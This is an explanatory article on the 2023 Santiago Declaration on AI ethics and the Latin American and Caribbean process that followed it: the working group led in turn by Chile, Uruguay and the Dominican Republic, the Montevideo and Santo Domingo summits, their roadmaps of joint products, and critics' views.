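# The Santiago Declaration's Follow-up: Aisén Etcheverry, Chile and Regional AI Governance in Latin America

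## The Santiago Declaration and the process it started

The Santiago Declaration is a non-binding text on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers and senior officials from 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted it in Santiago, Chile, on 23–24 October 2023, at the region's first intergovernmental summit on AI. They also set up a Working Group, led by Chile, to prepare a standing intergovernmental council on AI. Two more summits followed, in Montevideo in October 2024 and in Santo Domingo in June 2026. *Declaración de Santiago*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists countries that attended the Montevideo summit and summarises the Santo Domingo declaration. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, runs a separate series of conferences on the information society, which produced a different *Santiago Declaration* (2024).

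### Etcheverry's case for a common voice

The host was Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's minister of science, technology, knowledge and innovation from 2023 to 2025 under President Gabriel Boric. She trained as a lawyer. According to AS/COA's short profile *Aisén Etcheverry*, she had managed public policy for Amazon Web Services in the Southern Cone and had been the first director of Chile's national research agency.

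In a ministry press release that Mediabanco (2023) carried on the summit's opening day, Etcheverry said the main goal was to form a body through which the region could have a common voice on AI. Governments were already discussing the technology at the OECD, the UN and UNESCO, and she wanted the delegations to agree on a shared view and on how to represent Latin America in those talks, "ojalá desde Chile" (hopefully from Chile). After the signing, she told reporters that the UN would present a proposal on AI governance by December and that it would be historic for the region to arrive as a bloc, because Latin America had had no part in such conversations before. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) also quoted her as saying that no comparable chance to cooperate had come with the internet or with early machine learning.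 However, the ministers scheduled the Working Group's first meeting for the first half of 2024, so by December the region would have a shared text and a lead country, but the group would not yet have met.

Etcheverry also made a technical argument to le Priol (2024), who profiled her for *La Croix International*. She said that many speakers of Chile's indigenous languages have neither a phone nor a computer, so their data are missing from the web on which developers train their models. She wanted AI development to include these people, whether or not they went on to use the technology, because otherwise the tools would never be representative.

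Juan Carlos Lara, co-director of the Chilean digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, told le Priol that Etcheverry was the right person to lead a regional dialogue, but he saw a "tension" between Chile's role as coordinator and its own technological ambitions. The ministry's press release supports his view. In it, the ministry presented the summit as a boost to Chile's leadership in AI and cited Chile's strong showing in a new regional index from CENIA, the country's own National Center for Artificial Intelligence. A country can coordinate its neighbours while competing with them, but the neighbours then have some reason to ask whose views the common voice represents.

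### Who convened the summit, paid for it and signed

Etcheverry's ministry organised the meeting with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and with CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. An open forum with panels for companies, academics, legislators and civil society ran alongside the ministerial summit. The delegations had the first afternoon to negotiate the declaration and signed it the next day at La Moneda, the presidential palace. A draft had presumably circulated beforehand, but the short negotiating time may help explain why so much of the wording comes from existing documents.

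The ministers mentioned money only to record that UNESCO and CAF gave "technical and financial support" for the meeting, and they included no figures.

The number of signatories takes some sorting out, because the published declaration has no list of them. The ministry counted 18 countries on the opening day. Radio Nuevo Mundo and the government's investment agency, in InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), both gave 20 signatories and named the same ones, the original 18 plus Cuba and Ecuador:

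- **South America:** Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela
- **Mexico and Central America:** Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico
- **The Caribbean:** Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines

Some sources give figures higher than 20. The science ministry's 2026 handover report, MinCiencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno*, states that authorities from 24 countries took part, and Inria Chile (2023), a research centre whose director spoke at the forum, put attendance at more than 30 countries. Both figures are for attendance rather than signature, and neither source names the countries, so 20 is the safer number. Thirteen of the region's 33 sovereign states did not sign, among them Bolivia, Panama, Nicaragua, Haiti and most of the English-speaking Caribbean. Still, the signatories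 range from Cuba and Venezuela to El Salvador and Brazil, and governments that far apart politically could only have agreed on fairly general language.

### The UNESCO Recommendation and CAF

The declaration's main reference is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted on 23 November 2021. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that all 193 member states at the time approved it and that it is not binding. Its principles include proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and the Santiago text repeats them almost as a single list.

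Two tools go with the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire for judging how prepared a country is to apply it, and the Ethical Impact Assessment checks AI systems against its principles. UNESCO launched both in Prague in December 2022, after member states at very different stages of AI development had asked for help assessing where they stood. Chile ran its RAM in 2023 and was already using the tool when it hosted the Santiago meeting and recommended it to its neighbours. According to MinCiencia, the exercise included six regional workshops and one online session, with more than 300 participants, and the results fed into the 2024 update of Chile's national AI policy. According to an article from ILIA, the CENIA index, Chile was the first country in the world to finish the process and publish its report, and about 50 countries were working with the method,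 14 of them in Latin America.

CAF has helped shape the process as well as fund it. In May 2022, 17 months before the summit, its president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, and UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos signed a letter of intent to put the Recommendation into practice in the region. The two organisations pledged to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments, which would support governments with methods, guidelines and training (CAF, 2022). The idea of a council therefore came before both the summit and Etcheverry's time as minister. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, writing before October 2023, described the coming meeting as one that UNESCO and CAF would organise. In Santiago, the governments took up the existing plan, but dropped local authorities from it and added a working group as a step before the council. CAF also has an interest in AI as a lender. Its representative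 in Colombia later described its AI work as regional governance with UNESCO, a policy guide for governments, and financial instruments for AI projects.

### The diagnosis and the risks

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe has 14 opening paragraphs, 11 proclamations and a short list of decisions. Two complaints in the opening paragraphs make up most of its diagnosis.

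In the fourteenth paragraph, the ministers warn that developing countries' capacities and priorities have been absent or badly represented in the bodies that coordinate and govern technology worldwide. Etcheverry makes this argument, but the drafters credit it in a footnote to the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The ministers' other complaint, in the second paragraph, is about the region's place in the industry. They write that AI for the region should come from work with its people and should value them as researchers and developers, not only as "mere producers of raw data" or of manual annotations with little added value. Annotation here means labelling images and text by hand so that a model can learn from them.

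That phrase came from researchers. Footnotes 2 and 3 cite a "Montevideo Declaration" of 10 March 2023, an open letter written by participants at KHIPU, a Latin American machine-learning meeting at Uruguay's Universidad de la República, and presented at the closing ceremony. Mediabanco reported more than 100 signatures at the time; KHIPU's own report, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025), gives over 200. The letter is separate from the declaration that governments adopted in Montevideo in October 2024.

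The ministers kept the researchers' sentence about raw data almost word for word but were more cautious with the rest. In the KHIPU letter, the researchers asked that productivity gains from AI go directly into better working conditions and better jobs, above all for the most vulnerable. In their fifth proclamation, the ministers made it a priority to monitor AI's effect on workers and to "think about" forms of protection if these prove justified. The researchers also called for strengthening the sovereignty of Latin American countries in AI strategy and regulation, whereas the ministers expressed a hope for autonomy and independence in decision-making.

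The risks the ministers describe are social and political. They write that some uses of AI endanger human rights and cause fear and uncertainty about work, privacy and personal data, democracy and the functioning of the state, and new inequalities. They later add discrimination, exclusion and gender bias. They do not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. They include "human oversight and decision" in a long list of principles, but do not suggest that very capable systems might be hard to oversee.

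About a week later, Chile and Brazil endorsed the kind of warning that the Santiago Declaration left out. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the summit the British government hosted on 1–2 November, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The omission in Santiago therefore does not show that Chile, as host, rejected the concern. More likely, the drafters left it out because they were writing about the region's place in AI and worked from UNESCO, UN human rights resolutions and the KHIPU letter. Chile and Brazil were the only Latin American or Caribbean countries among the 28 on the Bletchley list, which supports the drafters' complaint about representation.

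### What the ministers proclaimed

Most of the 11 proclamations list things the signatories consider fundamental, positive or advisable, such as training for the population, investment, better data and inclusion. The first two go a little further. In the first, the countries say they will take the UNESCO Recommendation and its two tools into account when they design national policies, and will involve companies, academics and civil society. In the second, they agree to begin analysing the need for new legal frameworks and regulatory agendas. This analysis should consider the human rights principles and seek a balance between rules that apply before a system comes into use and support for a regional innovation ecosystem. A government could meet this commitment by doing the analysis and concluding that it needs no new law. The declaration sets no deadline and does not specify whether the countries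 should do this separately or together.

The eighth proclamation includes the idea of a common voice, but in a weaker form than Etcheverry's. The ministers want the countries to be able to "benefit from coordinated positions" on the future of AI in the region and the world. They do not commit to negotiating as a bloc, and the text sets out no procedure for agreeing on a joint position or choosing who would present it.

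In the eleventh proclamation, a single sentence on computing, the ministers say it is advisable to promote collaboration and the shared use of infrastructure and computing capacity. MinCiencia estimates that Latin America has between 1 and 2 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. Chile's leading cluster was built mainly for conventional scientific computing, and the ministry considered it poorly suited to training deep-learning models. Pooling machines is an obvious response for countries that cannot each afford enough of them, but the proclamation came with no site, owner or budget.

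### What they decided

The decisions at the end of the Santiago Declaration are the operative part. The third decision contains two tasks, which the table lists separately.

| Decision | Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Deepen the regional dialogue on AI, in line with the region's needs and interests | Nobody in particular | None |
| Approve a Working Group "with a view to" an intergovernmental council, within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation | The signatories, for the group; nobody in particular, for the council | None |
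| Elect Chile to head the group and ask it to call a working meeting | Chile | First half of 2024 |
| Name a focal point, the official who represents the country in the group | Every signatory | None |
| Consider asking UNESCO and CAF to go on supporting the group | The signatories | None for the request; two years for the support |
| Thank Chile's government | Nobody | None |
| Acknowledge the support of UNESCO and CAF | Nobody | None |

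Only Chile's task has both someone responsible for it and a deadline. The provision on focal points specifies who must act but sets no deadline, and the other provisions only express intentions or courtesies. The ministers agreed only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF for two more years of support. They gave the group no budget of its own, so its most likely source of help was support that nobody had yet requested.

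The plan for the council is even vaguer. Its stated purpose is to strengthen the region's AI capacities, but the ministers did not decide its membership, powers, seat or funding. The summit created only a group to prepare the council, though some readers thought the council itself had been established. Le Priol, for example, wrote a few months later that the summit had created a regional council, with Chile as chair for the first year.

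The Santiago Declaration is non-binding. It has no ratification clause, reporting duty, secretariat or penalty, so a country that never named a focal point would have broken a political promise but not a law. The UNESCO Recommendation it cites is also voluntary and adds shared vocabulary but no legal force. The signatories are bound by the human rights treaties they have ratified, and the ministers reaffirm their commitment to international human rights law in the opening paragraph, but those duties existed before the declaration and do not depend on it. The declaration's effect therefore depended on what governments chose to do next, starting with the meeting that Chile had to call by the end of June 2024.

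## How the working group was set up, led and handed on

In Santiago the ministers gave the Working Group a chair and promised to name focal points, but they wrote no rules for how it should operate. A procedure appeared a year later, in the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024). This is the roadmap of joint products for 2024–2025 that ministers approved at the second summit, in Montevideo. It describes a cycle of about a year:

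1. The focal points exchange proposals for joint products and rank them. They consider whether a product is feasible, whether technical assistance is available for it and whether the moment is right.
2. Ministers and senior officials approve the list at a summit.
3. Subgroups of interested countries take on the work. They agree on the scope, the milestones and who should take part, and they have 12 months unless the countries agree on an exception.
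4. The Working Group reviews progress every six months and takes the results, with any changes to the roadmap, to the next summit for endorsement.

Most of the bargaining seems to be over by the time the ministers meet. The Montevideo roadmap is dated 2 October 2024, the day before the summit there opened. Ahead of the third summit, Presidencia de Uruguay issued a resolution about sending Virginia Pardo, of the digital government agency Agesic, to Santo Domingo. The resolution already listed the declaration that ministers would adopt, the roadmap they would approve and the country that would take the chair. The focal points therefore probably shape the content more than the ministers do.

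UNESCO and CAF provide the technical help and the money. In the same summit's *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the ministers thanked the two organisations for offering to keep supporting the group "as technical secretary" and to help carry out the roadmap. They gave no funding amounts or staff numbers and did not commit their own governments to pay anything. In Santiago they had discussed requesting two years of support, which would have ended in October 2025. The Montevideo offer has no end date and also covers later revisions of the roadmap.

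This arrangement gives UNESCO and CAF some influence over the agenda, because the availability of technical assistance is a criterion for choosing products. A project that neither organisation can support would presumably rank low, even if many countries wanted it. Governments, in turn, use the roadmap to direct the two organisations' help, which is one of its stated purposes.

### Chile's year in the chair

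Chile's one task with a deadline was to call a working meeting by the end of June 2024. It is unclear whether Chile did so. There seems to be no published agenda, attendance list or set of minutes, and neither the Montevideo Declaration nor the roadmap mentions a meeting in those months. CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), which is easy to mistake for such a record, concerns a preparatory meeting of a different AI working group on 13 March 2024. Chile's science ministry and CENIA helped to coordinate that group, but it belonged to eLAC, the region's separate digital agenda.

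There is better evidence that the group did some work before October. In August, ministers meeting in Colombia referred to the Working Group and to a regional roadmap in preparation. In Montevideo, the ministers acknowledged the focal points' contribution to the first roadmap, and the introduction to the roadmap attributes the document to the Working Group. At least some governments must therefore have named focal points. These officials agreed on 11 products in five areas within a year of the Santiago summit, which is a reasonable output for a group with no budget or rules.

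It is harder to tell how much of this was Chile's doing. The ministers thanked Chile for its "leadership role", but they would probably have thanked any outgoing chair. Uruguay was organising the summit where the roadmap was due, and its officials may have done much of the drafting.

The wording of the 2024 texts also suggests that the group had remained fairly informal under Chile. A year after Santiago, the ministers resolved to "consolidate the creation" of the Working Group, and under the roadmap the group was to define its terms of reference "una vez establecido" (once established). Both phrases are odd for a body that had supposedly existed since October 2023. Chile had probably coordinated a network of contacts by message and video call, and the governments probably regarded Montevideo as the point at which the group took a settled form.

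### The Cartagena meeting

Colombia held its own ministerial summit on AI in Cartagena de Indias on 8–9 August 2024, two months before Montevideo. MinTIC's programme, *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, allotted 15 minutes on the second morning to adopting a declaration, with Colombia's technology minister, Mauricio Lizcano, presiding. The delegations had presumably settled the text beforehand.

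The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) of the Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe lists 17 participants. Fourteen of them had signed in Santiago: nine from South America (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay), three from Central America (Costa Rica, Guatemala and Honduras), and Cuba and the Dominican Republic. Curaçao, Guyana and Panama were new. El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela, six countries that signed in Santiago, are not on the Cartagena list.

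Most of the commitments are to exchange knowledge and good practice in three areas. On AI ecosystems, the countries would share experience with computing infrastructure, AI in government, and building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese on data that reflect the region. On education, they would exchange practice on training and certification, from basic to advanced skills. On governance, they reaffirmed human rights and data protection and asked that any international framework take account of the region's gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. They recommended UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology but listed a rival tool from the UN Development Programme alongside it, so Cartagena was less closely tied to UNESCO than Santiago had been.

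A second summit on the same subject within a year could have split the process. The ministers avoided this by presenting Cartagena as a stage between Santiago and Montevideo. They stressed the importance of the Santiago process and its Working Group, described their meeting as a contribution to the UN's Global Digital Compact, due for adoption that September, and said Montevideo would consolidate these efforts. They created no new body and gave the Working Group no instructions. OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026) likewise treats the text as part of the wider regional process but not as a formal UNESCO summit declaration. In Montevideo, however, the ministers expressed appreciation for initiatives by "the different countries of the region" without naming Cartagena.

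The Cartagena text is stronger on one point than the Santiago Declaration, which expressed only a hope for coordinated positions. In Cartagena, the ministers undertook to promote dialogue to agree on such positions in international forums and to defend the region's interests there. This is closer to the common voice that Etcheverry wanted, but the text still has no procedure for reaching a position.

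The 17 governments could not agree on whom to thank for supporting the meeting. In a footnote, Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph of thanks because it named organisations that do not represent every country in the region. Cuba did not specify which ones. The most likely are the Organization of American States, in which Cuba takes no part, and the Inter-American Development Bank, of which it is not a member, but the paragraph also names CAF, which is half of the Working Group's secretariat. A joint position on a contested question of AI policy would be considerably harder to agree on.

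### From Chile to Uruguay to the Dominican Republic

In October 2024 the ministers in Montevideo entrusted Uruguay with continuing the Working Group's work and deciding the procedural matters needed to carry out the roadmap. They set no end date for Uruguay's term, as they had set none for Chile's. The declarations also contain no rule for choosing a chair, but so far the country that hosts a summit has taken the chair there and kept it until the next one.

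Countries have therefore chosen the next chair by choosing the next summit host. According to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), the 20 countries taking part in Montevideo unanimously picked the Dominican Republic to host the third summit, with the support of UNESCO and CAF.

The handover came almost nine months late. The ministers had made the summit annual, and on 15 September 2025 Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) still listed it for 2 and 3 October. So the organisers apparently postponed it at short notice, and it took place on 25–26 June 2026. Uruguay, which could have expected to serve for a year, held the chair for almost 21 months.

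The delay exposed a weakness in the design. Only a summit approves roadmaps, and in practice the chair has changed only at summits, so when a host postpones one, the new roadmap and the change of chair both have to wait. Uruguay could keep the group going, but it had no obvious way to get a new list of products from ministers.

The Dominican Republic took over at the close of the summit. DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gave its term as 2026–2027. The Santiago and Montevideo texts contain nothing as definite, but these dates match the period of the new roadmap and may just mean "until the next summit".

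### How the mandate changed

The table compares the group's position after each summit. The Santo Domingo column follows the OECD's summary, *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), except for the chair's term, which comes from DiarioDigitalRD.

| | Santiago, 2023 | Montevideo, 2024 | Santo Domingo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A group "with a view to" a council | A space for permanent dialogue and periodic meetings | A permanent coordination body |
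| Tasks | Hold a working meeting and prepare the way for the council | Draft terms of reference, coordinate the roadmap and propose revisions | Monitor the roadmap, update its products and coordinate with other networks |
| Chair | Chile, no fixed term | Uruguay, no fixed term | Dominican Republic, 2026–2027 |
| UNESCO and CAF | Possible request for two years of support | Technical secretary | Continued backing |
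| Next summit | Not scheduled | Annual | Annual |
| Terms of reference | Not mentioned | The group is to draft them | Not in the summary |
| Intergovernmental council | The group's stated purpose | Not mentioned | Not in the summary |

The Working Group changed most in Montevideo, where it went from being a temporary step towards another institution to a permanent forum responsible for managing a list of products.

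The ministers had already made the working group permanent as a place for dialogue in 2024, and the first roadmap had already given it six-monthly reviews. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), a SciDev.Net report, nevertheless presented the permanent status as one of the results of the Santo Domingo declaration. That declaration added an emphasis on monitoring and on links with other networks. The ministers did not authorise the group or its chair to speak for the region in any of the three mandates.

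It is doubtful whether the group ever adopted its terms of reference. The ministers asked for them in October 2024, and the roadmap lists the task again without a deadline. No adopted version appears to be public, and the OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo Declaration does not mention one. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a summary could easily omit an administrative document and the group could have agreed on rules internally.

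The ministers may have contributed to the delay by assigning overlapping jobs. The group was to write its terms of reference, while Uruguay was to decide the procedural matters needed for the roadmap. If Uruguay settled each question as it arose, the members had little need to negotiate a formal text. The roadmap's procedure also covers much of what terms of reference would normally contain.

Still, it does not specify which countries belong to the group, whether Panama or Guyana could join without having signed in Santiago, or whether decisions require consensus. It also does not specify how long a chair serves or what happens if a summit is delayed. The lack of a rule for delays became a practical problem in 2025.

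### What happened to the intergovernmental council

The council was CAF and UNESCO's idea in 2022 and the Working Group's stated purpose in Santiago. In Cartagena in August 2024, the ministers described the Santiago process by its summit, Working Group and coming roadmap, but left out the council. The Montevideo Declaration does not mention it, even in the passages on Santiago. Neither the OECD's summary nor SciDev.Net's report on Santo Domingo refers to it, although only the full text of the Santo Domingo declaration could rule out a passing mention.

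None of these sources gives a reason, but the most plausible inference is that the Working Group took over the council's job. The first roadmap contains a method for drafting AI regulation, several practical guides and a series of workshops for decision-makers, which is close to the help CAF and UNESCO had planned for the council to give. Once the group was permanent and ministers had agreed to meet every year, a council would have been a third body with little left to do.

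Governments may also have wanted to avoid the commitments of a council, which would have required them to settle the practical questions they had left open in Santiago. In Montevideo they emphasised each country's power to set its own policies according to its interests and priorities. This is consistent with a reluctance to build a new institution, but such language is common in diplomatic texts and does not show that any government objected to the council.

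Concern about duplication could have had the same effect. The ministers in Montevideo wanted to avoid repeating work and asked the group to coordinate with eLAC and with Red Gealc, the region's network of digital government agencies. A separate AI council would have overlapped with both. But governments already knew both bodies when ministers approved the plan in 2023, so this can only be part of the explanation.

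The change of chair seems a weaker explanation. Chile had led the group created to prepare the council, and a new chair might have had other priorities, but the ministers in Cartagena left the council out while Chile still held the chair. CAF and UNESCO, which had proposed the council, stayed on as the secretariat and could have pressed to keep it on the agenda, so they had probably accepted the Working Group as a substitute.

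The ministers did not revoke the Santiago decision in Montevideo, and published accounts of Santo Domingo report no revocation there. The council may still formally be an aim of the process, and a later summit could return to it.

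## The Montevideo summit, its roadmap and what followed

Agesic, the digital government agency in Uruguay's presidency, organised the second summit with UNESCO and CAF on 3–4 October 2024. Diario Digital reported that 20 countries attended, while Telefónica, which took part, reported more than 20 in its *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*. The declaration lists no countries or delegates, so the number of countries that adopted it is uncertain. It is also unclear who spoke for Chile, which gave up the chair of the Working Group at this summit.

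Some members of UNESCO's business council on AI ethics, which Telefónica and Microsoft co-chair, also met in Montevideo to discuss gaps in AI training. According to Telefónica, the participants agreed to call on governments and companies to publicise training, support people through it and then connect them with jobs.

### What the ministers resolved

The main new decision in the Montevideo Declaration was to approve a roadmap of joint products in five areas. The ministers also made the Working Group a permanent forum, handed its leadership to Uruguay and agreed to hold a summit every year.

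In the opening paragraphs, the ministers recommended two tools. They wanted every country in the region to complete UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, so that the results would add up to a regional diagnosis, and they praised CAF's practical guide to designing AI policy. Both tools come from the organisations that support the process. Governments short of staff may find it easier to adopt a ready-made method that comes with help, but the ministers did not mention any alternatives, though they had done so in Cartagena two months earlier.

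The ministers also emphasised "the power of each country to establish its policies" according to its interests, priorities, circumstances, domestic rules and international commitments. They added that this should not mean ignoring regional and global governance. The wording protects governments that want strict AI laws as well as those that want none, and it probably made the roadmap easier to approve. But it also lets a country endorse a joint product and then leave it unused without breaking any commitment.

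Víctor Muñoz, a former chief information officer of Colombia's government, wrote a month after the summit that the Santiago and Montevideo declarations promoted the harmonisation of rules across the region (Muñoz, 2024, in *Inteligencia artificial*). That seems too strong for Montevideo. The ministers wanted different initiatives to be interoperable, meaning able to work together, and to avoid duplicated effort, but they did not undertake to align their national laws.

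### The 2024–2025 roadmap

The English text, *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), lists 11 products. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the main accounts of the 2026 summit do not identify the product as finished. UNESCO, CAF or a national agency may have published it separately.

| Area | Product | What was due | Delivery and follow-up |
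|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | 1.1 Governance models and regulation | A map of AI rules in the region and how they are changing | Unconfirmed |
| | 1.2 Method for regulatory proposals | A method for drafting AI rules and supervising compliance, plus annual progress reports | Unconfirmed |
| | 1.3 Disinformation mechanism | A subgroup of national institutions | Unconfirmed; the 2026 roadmap has a specialist group and a playbook |
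| Skills and the future of work | 2.1 AI literacy framework | A set of skills for countries to use in their literacy strategies | Unconfirmed |
| | 2.2 Workshops for leaders | Training for government decision-makers | Unconfirmed |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | 3.1 Women in AI | A forum for exchanging experience and a guide to gender in digital policy | Unconfirmed; the 2026 roadmap has an online course on gender and AI |
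| | 3.2 Racism and discrimination | A study of bias in AI for public security | Unconfirmed |
| Environment and climate | 4.1 Environmental good practice | A guide to using AI for disaster risk, conservation and energy | Unconfirmed |
| | 4.2 Environmental risks | A study of AI's water use, electricity demand and emissions | Unconfirmed |
| Infrastructure | 5.1 High-performance computing | A study of demand, shared use and financing | Unconfirmed; the 2026 roadmap has more infrastructure studies and workshops |
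| | 5.2 Data governance | Guidelines for policies on data used to train algorithms | Unconfirmed; the 2026 roadmap has a regional data standard |

According to the OECD's summary, the ministers in Santo Domingo valued the first roadmap's outcomes and credited it with advancing regional instruments for AI governance, which suggests that at least part of the list moved forward. But the summary does not identify the instruments, and ministers had little reason to criticise their own programme. The governments had promised in the roadmap to publicise all its initiatives, so it should be possible to check each product rather than rely on general praise.

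Nine of the 11 products were to result at least partly in a document, such as a study, guide or framework. The exceptions were the disinformation subgroup and the workshops. None required a government to pass a law, buy equipment or change how it used AI. The work was still at an early stage. In Santiago, for example, the ministers had called shared computing capacity advisable, and a year later they commissioned a study of how much capacity the region needed, which projects already existed and how countries might finance a joint one. The study was a sensible first step, but even if the Working Group had delivered it on time, it would not have given the region any more computing power.

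The 12-month horizon put the deadline at about October 2025. The governments exempted only the data governance guidelines (5.2), which they expected to take more than a year. They gave no reason and set no other date. The guidelines probably needed more time because they had to cover privacy, intellectual property and copyright, on which national laws differ and each country may need to consult several ministries.

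The Working Group was due to review progress every six months, so it should have held two reviews by the same date. It is unclear whether they took place.

### The delayed summit in Santo Domingo

The organisers do not appear to have given a public reason for moving the third summit from October 2025 to 25–26 June 2026. Some web pages still give the 2025 date, probably because they relied on announcements of the original date, such as the one in Dominican Today.

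The host agency, the Dominican government's technology office OGTIC, also changed directors. Bartolomé Pujals was director when the host was chosen in Montevideo, and Edgar Batista held the post by the time of the Dominican summit. A new director might have needed more time to prepare, but nothing directly connects the change with the postponement. The Working Group may also have been behind on the roadmap and preferred to meet when it had more to present. That is also speculation, and it would not explain why the October date was still in place in mid-September.

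The first roadmap's 12 months ended in October 2025, so the delay left the region without a new set of products for more than eight months. A subgroup running late could have used the time to finish its work, but one that had finished would have had to wait for endorsement.

More than 20 countries took part, according to Fernández's *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (2026). Civil society organisations also attended, including the ethics organisation Globethics. Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) dates its participation to 24 June, the day before the official opening, so there was probably a preparatory session that day.

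In 2024 Pujals wanted governments to show each other working systems at the summit. He proposed a demonstration session and a portfolio of cooperation projects, and told Diario Digital that he was particularly interested in interoperability and an AI model in Dominican Spanish. The new roadmap includes a regional standard for data infrastructure, which could help with interoperability, but the published summaries do not mention a language model.

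### The 2026–2027 roadmap

The ministers kept the same five areas and again set a horizon of 12 months. Although the roadmap's title covers two years, its products are therefore due around June 2027. The OECD's summary gives these examples:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents
- an open online course on taking gender into account in AI policy
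- a regional data infrastructure standard
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes

Muñoz describes a sandbox as a temporary test space where organisations and regulators try out a new technology and collect information for better rules.

The ministers presented this roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) described the agreement on concrete priorities as a further step beyond Santiago and Montevideo. The examples only partly support this. A standing specialist group and a response procedure are closer to operation than anything in the first roadmap, and officials can take a course as soon as it opens. But the infrastructure work still consists of studies and workshops, two years after the governments commissioned their first study on the subject. The data standard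 will have little effect until national agencies adopt it, which they are not required to do.

### How the disinformation product changed

The two roadmaps are easiest to compare on disinformation. Product 1.3 of the 2024 roadmap was a "coordination mechanism" to address AI's impact on disinformation. The Working Group was to convene a subgroup of the national institutions involved to exchange good practice and develop common initiatives. The governments wanted the subgroup to pay special attention to elections and the protection of democratic institutions, and to include companies, academics and civil society in the exchange.

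In 2026 the ministers agreed to set up the Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence. According to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, the group will consist of technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations. They will monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. A playbook would give governments steps to follow when an incident occurs.

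The new group is probably the successor to product 1.3, since both cover the same subject and are meant for coordination, but the published accounts do not link them. The 2024 subgroup may have worked well and recommended the specialist group as its next stage. It is also possible that the subgroup never met and the ministers replaced it with a design that depended less on national institutions. There is too little evidence to tell which.

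The change in membership may make assessments of disputed videos or recordings more credible, because governments and parties in power can spread disinformation themselves, above all during elections. However, outside specialists cannot order a platform to remove the material or tell an electoral authority to issue a correction. The playbook will therefore need to specify who can activate it, who decides that something is false and which national body then acts. Those decisions are harder to agree on than an exchange of good practice, and the summaries do not cover them.

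Luciana Benotti, a researcher on language models at Argentina's National University of Córdoba who did not attend the summit, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in the output of generative models. If she is right, the group cannot simply build a detector and share it among the countries. It will have to depend on people to check claims, and they work slowly compared with how fast a false recording can spread before a vote. Deciding in advance whom to call and what evidence to collect could still save time.

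### Outside assessments

After the Montevideo summit, Muñoz criticised Latin American initiatives as mainly declaratory, in contrast to the European Union's AI Act, a binding law with detailed provisions for supervision. He also wrote that the region lacked specialised bodies to supervise compliance. In his view, the two regions differed less in their ethical principles than in their institutions and their capacity to carry out what they had agreed.

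The comparison is somewhat unfair to the summits, because the Working Group lacks the EU's power to make law for member states. In Latin America, binding rules have to come from national legislatures, and Muñoz himself noted bills in Argentina, Brazil and Chile that sort AI systems by risk, as the European law does. His point about supervision is harder to answer. The governments had included supervision in product 1.2, the method for drafting AI rules, and UNESCO and CAF were to help any country that asked. That could improve the design of a supervisory body, but a government would still have to create and fund it.

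Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's Universidad de la República, raised a different objection to the 2026 agreement. He told SciDev.Net that it lacked the word "sovereignty", by which he meant using knowledge generated by and for the region. Lecumberry, who did not attend, otherwise welcomed the agreement, especially its work on disinformation, and considered regional agreements fundamental because AI is a geopolitical issue. He sits on the steering committee of KHIPU, whose participants had asked for stronger sovereignty in their 2023 letter.

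In Montevideo, the ministers had called the roadmap an instrument "to strengthen the digital sovereignty of our region", but they used the term only once, in an opening paragraph, and did not define it. The 2024–2025 roadmap itself does not use it. The roadmap items closest to the idea were the studies and guidelines on computing and data, and both subjects are still on the 2026 list. The omission in Santo Domingo therefore looks more like a loss of political language than the cancellation of a programme.

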